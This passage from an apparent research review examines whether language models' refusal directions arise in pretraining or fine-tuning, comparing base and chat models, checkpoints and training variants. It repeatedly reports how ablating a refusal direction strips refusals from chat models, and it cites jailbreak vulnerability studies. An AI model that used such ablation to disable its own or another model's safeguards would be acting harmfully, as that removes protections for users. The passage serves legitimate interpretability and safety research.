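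"Ancestry" could mean several things here, since chat models from one base model share their initial weights, their training history and the finished base model. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* offers a way to separate these. It repeated the pretraining of one of the base models twice, from the same initial weights and on the same text in the same order. Tiny numerical differences between computers made the runs diverge. After fine-tuning, the vulnerability of these models to each jailbreak prompt correlated at 0.844, much closer to the 0.814 for unrelated runs on that data than to the 0.985 for models from one base model. The transfer experiment didn't include these reruns. If a refusal direction transferred between them without a rotation, that would show that shared initial weights are enough to fix the basis, even when the models develop different weaknesses.

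Rotated transfer is evidence of similar structure, subject to the reservations about how the rotations were fitted, but it doesn't show where that structure came from. The twelve models had the same pretraining data and the same safety examples. Bosco and Srinivasan's models came from different developers, but all of them learned from human text about danger and apology and were then trained to turn down harmful requests. Given such similar training, fine-tuning could have produced similar refusal mechanisms in all of these models, or it could have strengthened mechanisms that pretraining had already produced. The experiments can't distinguish these possibilities, because they moved refusal directions only between models with safety training.

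### The missing comparison

The obvious next experiment would take the refusal direction from run A's chat model, rotate it into run B's coordinates, and test it in run B's base model. Base model B would have no safety training and no coordinates in common with chat model A, so neither its own safety training nor shared coordinates could explain a successful transfer.

Researchers should fit the rotation between the two base models on ordinary text. Chat model A uses nearly the same basis as base model A, so the same rotation should work for its refusal direction. This keeps chat-template tokens, safety training and the contrast between harmful and harmless requests out of the fit. It also makes the experiment harder, because the existing result relies heavily on template tokens.

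A failure in base model B would be informative only if the rotation worked in other cases. Researchers would need to check that it maps directions for unrelated concepts into base model B, as Murphy and Brostow's rotations did for words, and that it maps the refusal direction into chat model B. If both checks succeeded and the refusal direction still had no effect in base model B, fine-tuning would probably have created something that the base model lacks.

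If steering with the rotated direction made base model B refuse harmless requests, transfer from chat to base models would not depend on one being a copy of the other. That result would seriously weaken the view that transfer is only a by-product of shared coordinates. But it would not show that base model B connects harm to refusal on its own, since the toy base model also produced apologies when steered with the chat direction.

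Ablation could show more if base model B refuses some harmful requests unaided. Ablating the rotated direction should stop those refusals under the pretrained-refusal reading, but change little under the inherited-ingredients reading. Researchers should repeat the test with the direction from base model A, because ablating a chat direction can also stop refusals unrelated to harm.

This is difficult with the available models. The three base models behind the twelve chat models have a billion weights each, and Labunets found that another base model of that size, OLMo 2 1B, hardly refused anything. Larger models refuse more often in some studies, but repeating their pretraining takes a lot of compute. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* cites a project that pretrained ten models with 7 billion weights, using about 15,000 GPU-hours for each. Researchers could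 instead use existing base models from different developers, since Murphy and Brostow's rotations worked across families. But those models would also differ in their pretraining data, some of which might contain refusals written by other chat models.

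## Directions for other concepts in the same pair of models

Another control changes the concept but keeps the shared basis, which comparing separately pretrained models removes. Researchers can find directions for truthfulness, sentiment or formality in a base model and in its chat model, then measure how similar the two directions for each concept are. If each pair is as similar as the two refusal directions, the refusal directions are only as similar as any concept's directions would be after fine-tuning.

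The *excess similarity* of refusal is its cosine between the base and chat models minus the average cosine for *K* matched control concepts:

$$E = \cos(r_{\text{base}}, r_{\text{chat}}) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\cos\left(c^{(k)}_{\text{base}}, c^{(k)}_{\text{chat}}\right)$$

Here $c^{(k)}$ is the direction for control concept *k*. Son and colleagues did something similar within single models, subtracting the similarity of two control prompts from the similarity of two refusal prompts.

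Suppose, with invented numbers, that the refusal directions of a base and a chat model have a cosine of 0.62, far above chance. In the same two models, the control directions for truthfulness, sentiment and formality have cosines of 0.90, 0.86 and 0.82, which average 0.86. The excess for refusal is 0.62 − 0.86 = −0.24, so fine-tuning has changed the refusal direction more than the others. If the controls in a second pair of models have cosines of 0.66, 0.60 and 0.57, their average is 0.61 and the excess is 0.01, so the same refusal cosine of 0.62 is unremarkable. The spread of the controls also matters, because a gap of 0.24 is weak evidence if ordinary concepts differ from one another by that much.

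Refusal may predate fine-tuning even if the excess is near zero. Truthfulness directions are presumably similar because both models represent truth, and the same could hold for refusal. A clearly negative excess is more informative because it counts against the idea that fine-tuning simply reused an existing refusal direction. The inherited-ingredients reading predicts a negative excess wherever the model selects a refusal, because the link from harm to apology is new there. A positive excess might arise only because harmful and harmless requests differ so much in topic and wording that both models separate them more cleanly than they separate, for example, formal from informal text.

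### Truthfulness and refusal

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* comes close to this control, with truthfulness as the only comparison concept. The researchers subtracted average activations on false statements from those on true ones, using simple facts such as which country a city is in. They did this in the base and Instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral 7B, and in a version of Llama whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning. In Llama, the cosine similarities between the base and chat models' truthfulness directions were high.

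The base models' directions also worked in the chat models. The Llama base model's direction classified statements as true or false from the Instruct model's activations with 81–99% accuracy, depending on the topic. It was at most 2.3 percentage points less accurate than the Instruct model's own direction, and more accurate on three of the six topics. In Mistral, the base direction was at most 0.2 points less accurate than the Instruct model's own.

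To test steering, the researchers asked the models to label statements "TRUE" or "FALSE" and tried to reverse the labels by adding or subtracting the direction. They measured how far the gap between the two labels' probabilities moved, as a share of the largest possible move. For Llama's Instruct model, the average over the six topics was 0.76 with its own direction and 0.78 with the base model's. For Mistral, the results with the two directions never differed by more than 0.02.

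The refusal directions gave a very different result. The researchers found the very low cosines in Llama mentioned earlier. They also used base models' directions to change refusals in four chat models, including Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, which Kissane and colleagues had studied. The last column gives the effect of the base model's direction as a share of the effect of the chat model's own.

| Chat model | Intervention | No change | Own direction | Base direction | Share |
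|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B Instruct | Ablation, harmful requests | 98% refused | 1% | 95% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B Instruct | Steering, harmless requests | 0% | 100% | 8% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning only | Ablation, harmful requests | 99% | 79% | 99% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning only | Steering, harmless requests | 1% | 100% | 85% | 85% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Ablation, harmful requests | 98% | 0% | 87% | 11% |
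| Gemma 2 9B | Steering, harmless requests | 2% | 75% | 9% | 10% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | Ablation, harmful requests | 85% | 4% | 13% | 89% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | Steering, harmless requests | 3% | 68% | 27% | 37% |

The paper concludes that refusal directions transfer poorly from base to chat models. This holds for Gemma and for Llama's Instruct model, where truthfulness transferred fully and refusal hardly at all. But the conclusion is too strong for Qwen, where ablating the base model's refusal direction removed most refusals. For transfer from chat to base models, the paper relies on Kissane and colleagues, who made it work in all three of their base models.

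This asymmetry makes sense if the chat direction contains something the base direction lacks. In the toy model, the chat direction (1, 0.5) includes an apology and the base direction (1, 0) does not. But the base direction should still work in the toy chat model if the intervention comes before the block that links harm to apology. Ablating (1, 0) at every layer would remove harm before that block could read it, so the apology would never form. Qwen behaves roughly like this. Gemma and Llama's Instruct model do not, so their refusals must draw on something besides the one direction found in the base model. This is a problem for the simplest version of the inherited-ingredients reading, in which the base model's harm direction feeds the chat model's refusals. Harm may lie along several directions, or the base model's vector may mostly reflect wording.

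The refusal directions from the two Llama chat models matched each other better than they matched the one from their base model. One of the chat models, Tülu 3, had only supervised fine-tuning. Ablating its direction in the other, the Instruct model, cut refusals from 98% to 36%, and steering with it raised refusals of harmless requests from 0% to 98%. A different team made Tülu 3 from the same base model, so it is not an earlier stage of the Instruct model. Two separate rounds of fine-tuning therefore produced directions with much the same effect. Both may have created something new from similar examples of refusal, or both may have strengthened something in the base model that the usual extraction method missed.

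Factual knowledge shows the opposite asymmetry. Copying activations for facts from the base model into the chat model almost always worked, but copying them from chat to base often failed. The researchers conclude that chat models can still use the base model's representations of facts and have added new ones. If the chat model had simply kept the base model's way of refusing, it should have been able to use the base model's refusal direction as well.

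### Different prompts and positions

The comparison between truthfulness and refusal in Llama is not entirely fair. For truthfulness, the researchers gave the base and chat models the same text and took the direction from layer 12 at the last token of the statement. For refusal, they gave the chat models requests in their official chat formats but gave the base model requests after a plain "User:" label. The refusal direction selected as best came from layer 11 in all three models but from different token positions: the last in the Instruct model, the second from last in Tülu 3 and the fourth from last in the base model. Because the base model's prompt format is so short, the fourth from last token is probably at or near the end of the request, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations reflect harm more than refusal.

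Two directions can have a low cosine because the prompt format changed, even if the model's weights did not. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that, within the same model, truth directions from bare statements mostly had low cosines with those from prompts that included an instruction, while directions from differently worded instructions were close to one another. Some of the gap between the refusal directions in Llama may therefore come from the prompts.

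Gemma is a better test because the researchers used layer 23 and the last token in both versions, and the base model's prompt differed from the official one mainly in the label for the assistant. The base model's direction still had only about a tenth of the effect of the chat model's own. Kissane and colleagues had found that the base version of Gemma 2 9B refuses and that its own direction controls those refusals. If the two studies found similar vectors, this base model had a working refusal direction that the chat model no longer depends on.

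The measures also differ. A truthfulness vector only has to change which of two words the model picks, while a refusal vector has to change the opening of a free reply. The vectors that carried over from base to chat in Llama 2 7B, including one for refusal, also only had to change a multiple-choice answer. Steering also depends on the vector's length. If the base model's difference vector between harmful and harmless requests is shorter than the chat model's, adding it unscaled shifts the chat model's activations less. Ablation doesn't have this problem, because it uses only the vector's direction.

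### Features the base model already has

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) looked beyond truthfulness and compared tens of thousands of directions at once. They used sparse autoencoders, which split each activation into a few features from a large learned dictionary. They trained autoencoders with 65,536 features each, 100 of them active at a time, on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, and then applied them to the matching chat models.

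The dictionaries still worked, but their accuracy fell by 5–10%. Most of the loss came from switching from web text to conversations, which raised the unexplained share of the variance by about 5%. Switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2–3%. The Qwen models showed almost no loss, which the researchers attribute to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pretraining data.

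This confirms that base and chat models share a basis, since McCann's dictionaries failed on models from other pretraining runs until he rotated them. It is weaker evidence about refusal, because reconstruction accuracy is an average over all tokens. A direction that matters only on the tokens just before a reply could change completely without affecting the average much.

Galichin and colleagues also tested whether the dictionaries work only because the two models' activations are nearly identical. They selected tokens for which the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, about 13–17% of the total. On these tokens, the base dictionary's reconstruction was still closer to the chat activation than the base model's own activation was. But of all the features active in either model on the same token, only 10–50% were active in both. They call this *feature drift*, meaning that fine-tuning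 changes when existing features become active instead of adding new ones.

They tested the idea on refusal in Gemma 2 2B. They ranked features by how much more active they were on harmful than on harmless requests, once in the base model and once in the chat model. They built the closest possible copy of the chat model's refusal direction from the top 64 features in each ranking.

| Features chosen by their activity in | Cosine with the chat model's refusal direction | Safe replies to harmful requests after ablation | Refusals of harmless requests after steering |
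|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.34 | about 70% | under 5% |
| Chat model | 0.51 | about 10% | about 50% |

Both interventions were made in the chat model, which already replied safely to nearly all harmful requests. Only 5 of the 64 features appeared in both rankings. So the features that respond to harmful requests in the base model mostly differ from those that carry refusal in the chat model, even though both sets come from the base model's dictionary. This fits a version of the inherited-ingredients reading in which fine-tuning attaches refusal to features that had a different role in the base model.

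Two things limit that conclusion. A cosine of 0.51 means that the 64 features account for 26% of the direction's squared length, so a new component could account for much of the rest. Even the best-fitting combination of 64 random vectors in this model's 2,304 dimensions would have a cosine of about √(64/2304) = 0.17 with the direction. The prompts also differed again. The base model's activations came from a line break after the request and the chat model's from the last marker of its chat format, so some of the 59 features that changed may reflect the format.

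### The position where the answer forms

Fine-tuning changes some token positions more than others. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) trained simple classifiers, or probes, on the activations of six base models and tested them on the post-trained versions, and vice versa. The main task was to tell whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. Laubrock scored the probes by *d′*, which is roughly the number of standard deviations between the two groups' average scores, with 0 meaning chance.

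At the tokens of the text itself, the probes carried over almost perfectly, with an average loss of at most 0.15 at any depth. Many probes had the maximum score, which could hide a small loss, but even on short chat messages, the hardest material, the largest loss was only 0.16. At the last token of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, the average loss reached 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the layers, compared with 0.5 to 1.1 for other judgments, including whether a statement is true. The probes mostly kept some accuracy there, so fine-tuning had reorganised the representation without replacing it.

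Refusal directions usually come from tokens just before the reply, close to where Laubrock found the reorganisation. The truthfulness directions in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* came from the end of the statement. A truthfulness direction taken just before an answer might well be less similar between the two models too, and the excess for refusal would then be much closer to zero than the Llama results suggest. The good transfer at text positions may also be largely due to wording, since a classifier using only word frequencies separated the texts as well as the probes did.

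Laubrock then copied activations between the base and fine-tuned versions of two models, OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B. Halfway through the network, copying the activations that came after the text carried over the whole difference between the versions, while copying those of the text itself left the answers unchanged. In the lower layers of Apertus, the activations of the text also carried part of the difference.

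A base model can represent something that its answers don't use. For example, probes perfectly separated true from false negated statements (such as that a city is *not* in a certain country) in both base models. The models' own answers scored only 0.80 in OLMo 2 and −0.88 in Apertus, which tended to rank false statements as truer than true ones. After supervised fine-tuning, the scores rose to 3.36 and 4.54.

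The truth direction also changed. In both base models, a probe trained on simple statements classified negated ones backwards, apparently because it responded to whether the city and country matched, regardless of the "not". After fine-tuning, it classified them correctly. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) likewise describes several truth directions, some more general than others, whose arrangement changes between base and chat models. Truthfulness is therefore not a fixed standard for measuring refusal, and the result depends on the kind of statement researchers use.

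Laubrock also trained the kind of link that the inherited-ingredients reading proposes. He fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus 1,994 judgments of whether a person or an AI wrote a news article. The model's answers on new articles scored 4.28 with correct training labels and 0.13 with random ones, so fewer than 2,000 examples were enough to connect information in the text to an answer. The link also depended on the examples. On short chat messages, where different features mark AI writing, the same training pushed the score below chance, to −0.58. Fine-tuning on refusals might similarly attach them to whatever distinguishes the harmful requests in the training data, whether or not that is harm.

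### A base model that seldom refuses

A low cosine for refusal could also come from a noisy estimate of the base model's direction. In the invented example, if refusal directions computed from separate samples of prompts have a cosine of only 0.50 in the base model and 0.98 in the chat model, noise multiplies the refusal cosine between the models by √(0.50 × 0.98) = 0.70. Correcting for this raises the refusal cosine from 0.62 to 0.89. If the control directions have a cosine of 0.98 between samples in both models, the same correction raises their average cosine between the models only from 0.86 to 0.88. Refusal's excess over the control average then changes from −0.24 to 0.01.

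Real refusal directions seem to be more reliable than that. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) fine-tuned the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B in three ways: ordinary supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning with added written reasoning about whether each request was harmful, and training on preferred and rejected replies. In all three models, every method moved the refusal direction away from the base model's, and the resulting directions also differed from one another. When they resampled the prompts, the directions kept cosines above 0.9, except in the early and middle layers of the fine-tuned Qwen3 models, where they were 0.7–0.8. With a reliability of 0.9 in both models, noise would lower a true cosine of 0.90 only to 0.81.

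This is good evidence that fine-tuning changes the direction and that the training method matters. But Nguyen and colleagues did not measure other concepts, so the change may not be specific to refusal.

Rare refusals could lower the cosine in another way, by diluting the refusal part of the base model's average. Suppose that two models represent requests and refusals along exactly the same two perpendicular directions, but that the base model refuses 21% of harmful requests and the chat model 98%, as in Llama-3.1-8B. If the part that reflects the request has length 1 and the part that reflects refusal has length *k*, the cosine between the two models' directions is

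$$\cos = \frac{1 + (0.21k)(0.98k)}{\sqrt{1 + (0.21k)^2}\,\sqrt{1 + (0.98k)^2}}$$

With *k* = 1 this is 0.84, and it is at least 0.76 for every value of *k*. So if the models refused in the same way but at different rates, we would see a modest negative excess, but not the very low cosine in Llama. The remaining explanations are a real change in the direction, the mismatch in prompts and positions, or both.

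### What a fair comparison needs

Researchers should give the base and chat models exactly the same prompts, for refusal and for every control. Plain labels for user and assistant work in both models. Control statements should also appear as user messages, so that researchers can take all the directions from the same position, just before the reply. A second set of directions, taken at the end of the user's text, would show whether refusal changes more than the controls only at the position before the reply.

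Researchers should also choose the layer and position before they see the cosines. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* does this by using, for all twelve of its chat models, the layer and position that passed its filters in the most models. Choosing the best layer and position separately for each model, as the Llama comparison did, can make two similar models look different.

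Controls also need to match refusal in split-half reliability and in strength. Nguyen and colleagues measure strength by dividing the length of the direction by the average length of the activations at that layer, which makes models and layers comparable. A contrast that the base model separates as strongly as harmful and harmless requests, such as medical versus cooking questions, would be a fairer control than a subtle difference in tone.

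Finally, some controls should be behaviours that fine-tuning trains, such as asking a clarifying question or answering in a list. Fine-tuning is unlikely to change how a model represents a city's location, so almost any trained behaviour could have a negative excess compared with truthfulness. If refusal changes no more than these behaviours, its low cosine reflects training on replies in general rather than anything specific to refusal.

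## Following refusal through training, and changing the training

The comparisons so far use finished models. Some developers also publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Researchers can use these to find when a direction appears and when it starts to control refusal. They can also change the training and see whether the direction changes.

### Harm directions in 39 checkpoints

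In 2026, Maruyama and Pace studied 39 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, from the random starting weights to the final Instruct model. At each checkpoint, they computed the usual difference of averages between harmful and harmless prompts at layer 15. They did this for harm in general and for seven categories, including violence, privacy violation and financial crime. They did not check whether the model refused, so these are harm directions rather than refusal directions.

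Even when the model's weights were random, the directions ranked new harmful prompts above harmless ones about 90% of the time. An untrained model cannot recognise harm, but it gives each token its own random vector, so prompts that share words have similar activations, and the harmful prompts shared many words.

Maruyama and Pace then had a language model reword the test prompts with different vocabulary. Early scores fell to 60–80% in some categories (chance is 50%) but stayed near the maximum for violence and privacy. The untrained model scored close to chance only when each harmless prompt kept the sentence structure of a harmful one and replaced its dangerous content. With those prompts, scores mostly rose with training, as expected if the model is learning something about harm. Paraphrasing the harmless versions raised the early scores again, so differences in sentence structure can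 also raise scores.

Two controls help to interpret these scores. With randomly shuffled labels, the average score over 20 attempts was 51%, although single attempts varied much more at late checkpoints. A direction for truthfulness, extracted from statements about cities, did not start near the maximum and improved during pretraining, so this method does not always give high scores at random weights. This may just be because the wording of the truthfulness prompts contains fewer clues.

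The directions changed in three phases: early and middle pretraining, late pretraining, and the stages after pretraining. Cosines were high within each phase but lower between phases. The largest shift came between the base model and supervised fine-tuning, and it lasted through DPO to the final model. The directions for all seven categories shifted in much the same way, and Maruyama and Pace leave open whether the whole basis rotated.

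Training seems unlikely to have rotated the whole basis, since coordinates stayed in place in the base and chat pairs that Sweeney tested. But *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* found that supervised fine-tuning of the same Olmo model also turned three directions for moral content by about 40 degrees (a cosine of 0.757). Some of the shift in the harm directions may therefore be a general effect of training the model to answer instructions.

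Maruyama and Pace also steered the Instruct model with directions from different checkpoints. Without steering, it refused 31% of a balanced mix of harmful and harmless prompts. Directions from the earliest checkpoints made its output incoherent or had no reliable effect on refusal. Directions from about step 100,000 onward changed the refusal rate modestly in the expected way. Directions from after pretraining worked much better, and adding even a small amount of them greatly increased refusals. Subtracting a direction lowered refusals only a little, so the model seems to refuse for reasons that the direction does not fully capture.

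Step 100,000 is in the first stage of pretraining, before the midtraining mix with its instruction data. So the Instruct model's refusals respond to something the model had already learned to represent by then, whether harm itself or the usual wording of harmful requests. This fits the inherited-ingredients reading well, but it doesn't show whether the base model connected that representation to refusal, because all the steering took place in the Instruct model.

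### A weak precursor that does not grow

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* also compares the refusal direction of Olmo 3 7B Instruct with the direction that the same prompts give in the base model. Both are taken from layer 16, at the marker where the chat model is about to answer. Their cosine is 0.155, while 95% of random directions with the same spread as the model's activations had a cosine below 0.070. The base model therefore has a real precursor of the chat direction, but only about 2.4% of the chat direction's squared length lies along it. Noise does not explain the low overlap, since both directions had a split-half reliability of 0.99.

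The precursor also did not move towards the chat direction as pretraining went on. Over 13 checkpoints, its cosine with its final form rose from 0.93 to 1.0, while its cosine with the chat direction stayed between 0.139 and 0.155. We might expect the two directions to converge if pretraining had been building the mechanism that fine-tuning later strengthens. But all 13 checkpoints come from the last stage of pretraining, after midtraining, so they cannot show how the precursor formed.

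The paper contrasts 0.155 for refusal with 0.999 for moral content, which exaggerates the difference. The 0.999 measures how close the moral directions came to their final form *within pretraining*. Between the base and chat models, the moral directions' similarity is 0.757, which would put refusal's excess similarity at 0.155 − 0.757 = −0.60. This gap is still large, but the two kinds of direction were measured at different token positions. The moral directions come from averages over the tokens of a text, while the refusal direction comes from just before the reply, where Laubrock found that fine-tuning changes representations most. The moral directions also had a cosine of 0.869 with their final form after only 1,000 training steps, which suggests that they partly reflect vocabulary.

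### The stage at which ablation begins to work

Labunets examined when in training the direction starts to control refusal, using five released versions of OLMo 2 1B: the base model, the versions after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and after a round of reinforcement learning, and the final Instruct model. For each version, Labunets computed a direction at every layer from 60 harmful prompts and measured how much ablating it reduced refusals.

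The base model had few refusals to remove, while the four later versions refused nearly all the prompts before ablation. A working direction was present after supervised fine-tuning, but ablation had much less effect at that stage than at the later ones. The directions from supervised fine-tuning onwards were closely aligned with the final one. The later stages therefore seem to have kept the direction and made refusal depend on it more. But they also differ in data and number of updates, so the comparison can't identify which change caused this.

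The base model in this comparison appears to be the one that Altaf found is not the parent of the released fine-tuned version. If so, the low similarity between its direction and the later ones is uninformative. The result for behaviour still holds in a weaker form, since it describes a base model of the same size and design, not the one developers fine-tuned. Repeating the test on the likely parent would take little effort. Labunets notes that the base model could have other refusal mechanisms that this method does not detect.

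### How a repeated refusal word moves activations

Supervised fine-tuning might create a direction like this because many refusals start the same way. Labunets works out what happens when the refusal to every harmful prompt begins with the same token *r*, such as "I".

Let *h* be the final activation before the reply, after normalisation, and let $u_k$ be the row of the output matrix for token *k*. This row is the token's *output vector*. The model gives token *k* the score $u_k \cdot h$ and turns the scores into probabilities:

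$$p_k = \frac{e^{u_k \cdot h}}{\sum_j e^{u_j \cdot h}}$$

Training lowers the loss on the correct first token:

$$\ell = -\log p_r = -\,u_r \cdot h + \log \sum_j e^{u_j \cdot h}$$

The first term has the gradient $-u_r$. Differentiating the second gives each output vector weighted by its token's probability, so

$$\nabla_h \ell = -\,u_r + \sum_k p_k u_k$$

Gradient descent moves against the gradient. With a step of size *γ*, the activation would become

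$$h' = h + \gamma\,(u_r - \bar u), \qquad \bar u = \sum_k p_k u_k$$

The push is towards the refusal word's output vector, $u_r$, and away from the average output vector of the words the model currently predicts. Because $u_r$ is the same for every harmful prompt, the pushes share a large component unless the predicted words' average cancels it.

Suppose only two openings are possible, "Sure" with output vector (1, 0) and "I" with (0, 1). An activation of (1, 0) gives "Sure" a probability of 73% and "I" 27%. The average output vector is (0.73, 0.27), so the push is (0, 1) − (0.73, 0.27) = (−0.73, 0.73). With *γ* = 1, the push moves the activation to (0.27, 0.73) and raises the probability of "I" to 61%.

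If harmless requests keep their ordinary answers, their activations receive no such push on average, so the difference between the harmful and harmless averages gains a component along $u_r - \bar u$. This component may be *D*, the part that fine-tuning adds to the base model's direction.

Training changes weights rather than activations, which complicates the picture. Let *J* be the matrix that describes how the activation depends on each weight. For a small step of size *η*, the activation changes by about

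$$\Delta h \approx -\eta\, J J^\top \nabla_h \ell$$

This change can point in a different direction from the push, but its dot product with the push is $\eta \lVert J^\top \nabla_h \ell \rVert^2$, which is never negative. A small step on a prompt therefore cannot make that prompt's refusal word less likely.

Refusal directions usually come from middle layers, where the same reasoning applies less directly. The gradient at a middle layer is the gradient at the final layer passed back through the layers between them. Training therefore pushes a middle-layer activation in whatever direction the later layers most readily turn into the refusal word.

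### Why a new direction can work in the old model

At the start of fine-tuning, the output vectors and the later layers are still the base model's own. The push therefore points towards something that the base model already turns into "I". Suppose researchers add $v = \gamma\,(u_r - \bar u)$ to the base model's final activation on a harmless request for which it expects the same openings. The score of the refusal word, relative to the average score of the expected words, rises by

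$$(u_r - \bar u) \cdot v = \gamma\,\lVert u_r - \bar u \rVert^2$$

This is positive unless the two vectors are identical. The calculation requires only an unchanged basis and a pretrained output vector for "I", which every base model has. The base model doesn't have to have refused a request or to recognise harm. A refusal mechanism created entirely by fine-tuning could therefore transfer to the base model, much as the chat direction did in the toy model.

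The same calculation could explain two earlier results. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, refusal directions transferred well between two chat models that different teams had made from the same Llama base model. If both teams trained on refusals with similar openings, training would have pushed both models' refusal directions towards the same pretrained output vectors. The base model's direction may have worked poorly in these chat models because it was never pushed towards those vectors.

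The account has gaps. The later layers change over thousands of training steps, so a push that suits the base model may no longer suit the model by the end. Making "I" more likely is also not enough to produce a refusal, because many helpful answers also start with "I". Training on later words, such as "cannot", presumably adds further pushes, but the derivation covers only the first token. It also doesn't cover DPO or reinforcement learning, which use different losses.

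Labunets tested the account by taking one tiny training step on each harmful prompt, recording how the activation changed, and restoring the weights. The average change pointed along the refusal direction when the target was the first word of a refusal, and the opposite way when the target was the first word of a compliant answer or a random English word. At layer 7, the main axis of these changes had an average cosine of 0.56 with the refusal direction, so the first word accounts for perhaps a third of the direction's squared length.

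However, Labunets ran this test on the Instruct model, which already refuses. A step towards "I" in that model might follow the existing refusal direction, whatever stage of training produced that direction. A more direct test of the origin would take the same steps in the parent base model and check whether they point towards the refusal direction that later appears in the Instruct model.

### Refusals with different openings

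If a repeated opening concentrates refusal in one direction, then varied openings should spread it over several. Labunets measures the spread by *stable rank*. For a matrix *M* with one row per prompt, this is

$$\mathrm{sr}(M) = \frac{\lVert M \rVert_F^2}{\lVert M \rVert_2^2}$$

which is the total squared size of the rows divided by the part that lies along the strongest single direction. A value of 1 means that all the rows lie along one line. For the matrix that records each refusal's first token, the stable rank is 1 divided by the share of the most common token. It is 1 if every refusal starts with "I", and 4 if four openings are equally common.

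Labunets paired 40 harmless chemistry questions with refusals that began with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first tokens, and fine-tuned a separate copy of OLMo 2 1B Instruct on each set. He trained each copy until it refused at least 60% of the questions. With more first tokens, the activations on refused questions had a higher stable rank, and ablating a single direction removed fewer refusals. The largest drop in refusal rate from ablation during training was 55 percentage points with 8 first tokens and 37.5 with 16.

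The prompt set is small, and each direction was tested on the same questions it was computed from. But every version used the same questions, so the differences come from the wording of the refusals. Fine-tuning data can therefore affect how a model implements refusal, and can teach it to refuse a harmless subject. The experiment does not show what a base model contributes, because every copy started from a chat model that already had a refusal direction.

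The training method also affects the refusal direction. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned three base models in three ways. In all three models, the directions from ordinary supervised fine-tuning and from preference training were more similar to each other than to the direction from training with written reasoning. Labunets's derivation suggests a reason. A model that writes its reasoning first does not begin its reply with a refusal word, so training does not push the activation before the reply towards one. Nguyen and colleagues did not test this explanation, and their preference training also used a smaller set of prompts.

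### Changing the last data in pretraining

A different kind of experiment keeps the fine-tuning fixed and changes the pretraining. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) started from one checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B that had been trained on 49 billion tokens. They trained six branches from it, each on a further 500 million tokens of a single kind of text, such as ordinary web pages, mathematics or safety text. The safety text contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft replies and critiques of those drafts. They then gave all six branches the same supervised fine-tuning, which included examples of refusal.

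After this fine-tuning, the branches refused harmful requests at almost the same rate. Lu and colleagues then trained them further on data that did not target safety, which made them refuse less. The branch that had read safety text last kept more of its refusals:

| Model and further training | Points of refusal lost, web text last | Points of refusal lost, safety text last |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B, DPO for helpfulness | 32.2 | 24.0 |
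| OLMo 2 1B, reinforcement learning on arithmetic | 16.9 | 6.1 |
| Pythia 1B, DPO for helpfulness | 25.3 | 10.5 |

The OLMo comparison is cleaner because the two Pythia branches started from different refusal rates. In the arithmetic experiment, both branches learned the task equally well, so the difference between them is not due to one learning less.

The order of the data mattered as well as its content. Two more branches were trained on the same safety text and filtered web text, but in opposite orders. Averaged over three sets of harmful requests, refusal fell under DPO by 20.9 points in the branch trained on the safety text last and by 35.9 points in the branch trained on it first.

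Two models can therefore refuse equally often and still differ in how firmly training has established refusal. Exposure to refusal phrases alone does not seem to explain the difference. Another branch was trained on discussions of AI values and rules for AI behaviour. These contained more explicit refusal language than the safety text but gave the model little protection. Exposure to harmful situations and criticism of harmful replies may matter more, as we would expect if fine-tuning attaches refusal to representations from pretraining.

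The safety branch's advantage shrank when the same 500 million tokens came later in pretraining, from 9.1 points after 49 billion tokens to 3.0 after 504 billion and about 0.5 after 4 trillion. The protected model also refused more harmless requests. Lu and colleagues attribute refusal to supervised fine-tuning, so their result concerns how well refusal lasts, not whether the base model had it. Because the branches share a parent checkpoint, researchers could compare their refusal directions without a rotation and see whether the more durable refusals use a different direction.

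Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, added refusals to the pretraining data. They trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens, introducing safety material from the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. Until they introduced it, they trained the models only on text rated as safe. The safety material included harmful web text rewritten with explanations of the danger, and conversations in which an assistant declines a request.

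With ordinary sampling, the base models that received the safety material after 20% or 60% of pretraining completed harmful prompts most safely. The model trained only on safe text was the least safe. So pretraining data can make a model behave more safely before any fine-tuning, at least when it includes deliberate safety lessons. Starting earlier also means more safety material in total, so the experiment can't fully separate the effects of timing and amount.

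Sam and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on the final layer to tell safe from unsafe web text. The classifiers did better the earlier the safety material started. The model that separated safe from unsafe text most clearly was therefore not the safest under ordinary sampling, which is further evidence that recognising harm is different from acting on that recognition.

Their safety material combined several ingredients, but some existing models separate them. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) uses six released versions of a model of the same size, one of which adds explicit refusal dialogues to the other safety data. Comparing the base models with and without those dialogues would show whether refusals in pretraining create a direction that a base model uses by itself. Researchers could also check their tests on a base model known to have learned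 refusal in pretraining.

### Small models that refuse an arbitrary task

Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, studied refusal in models whose pretraining contained no refusals. They trained two-layer transformers on two tasks, copying the first symbol of a string and copying the last. Each input showed four short strings with their answers, then a fifth string without one, and the model had to infer the task from the examples.

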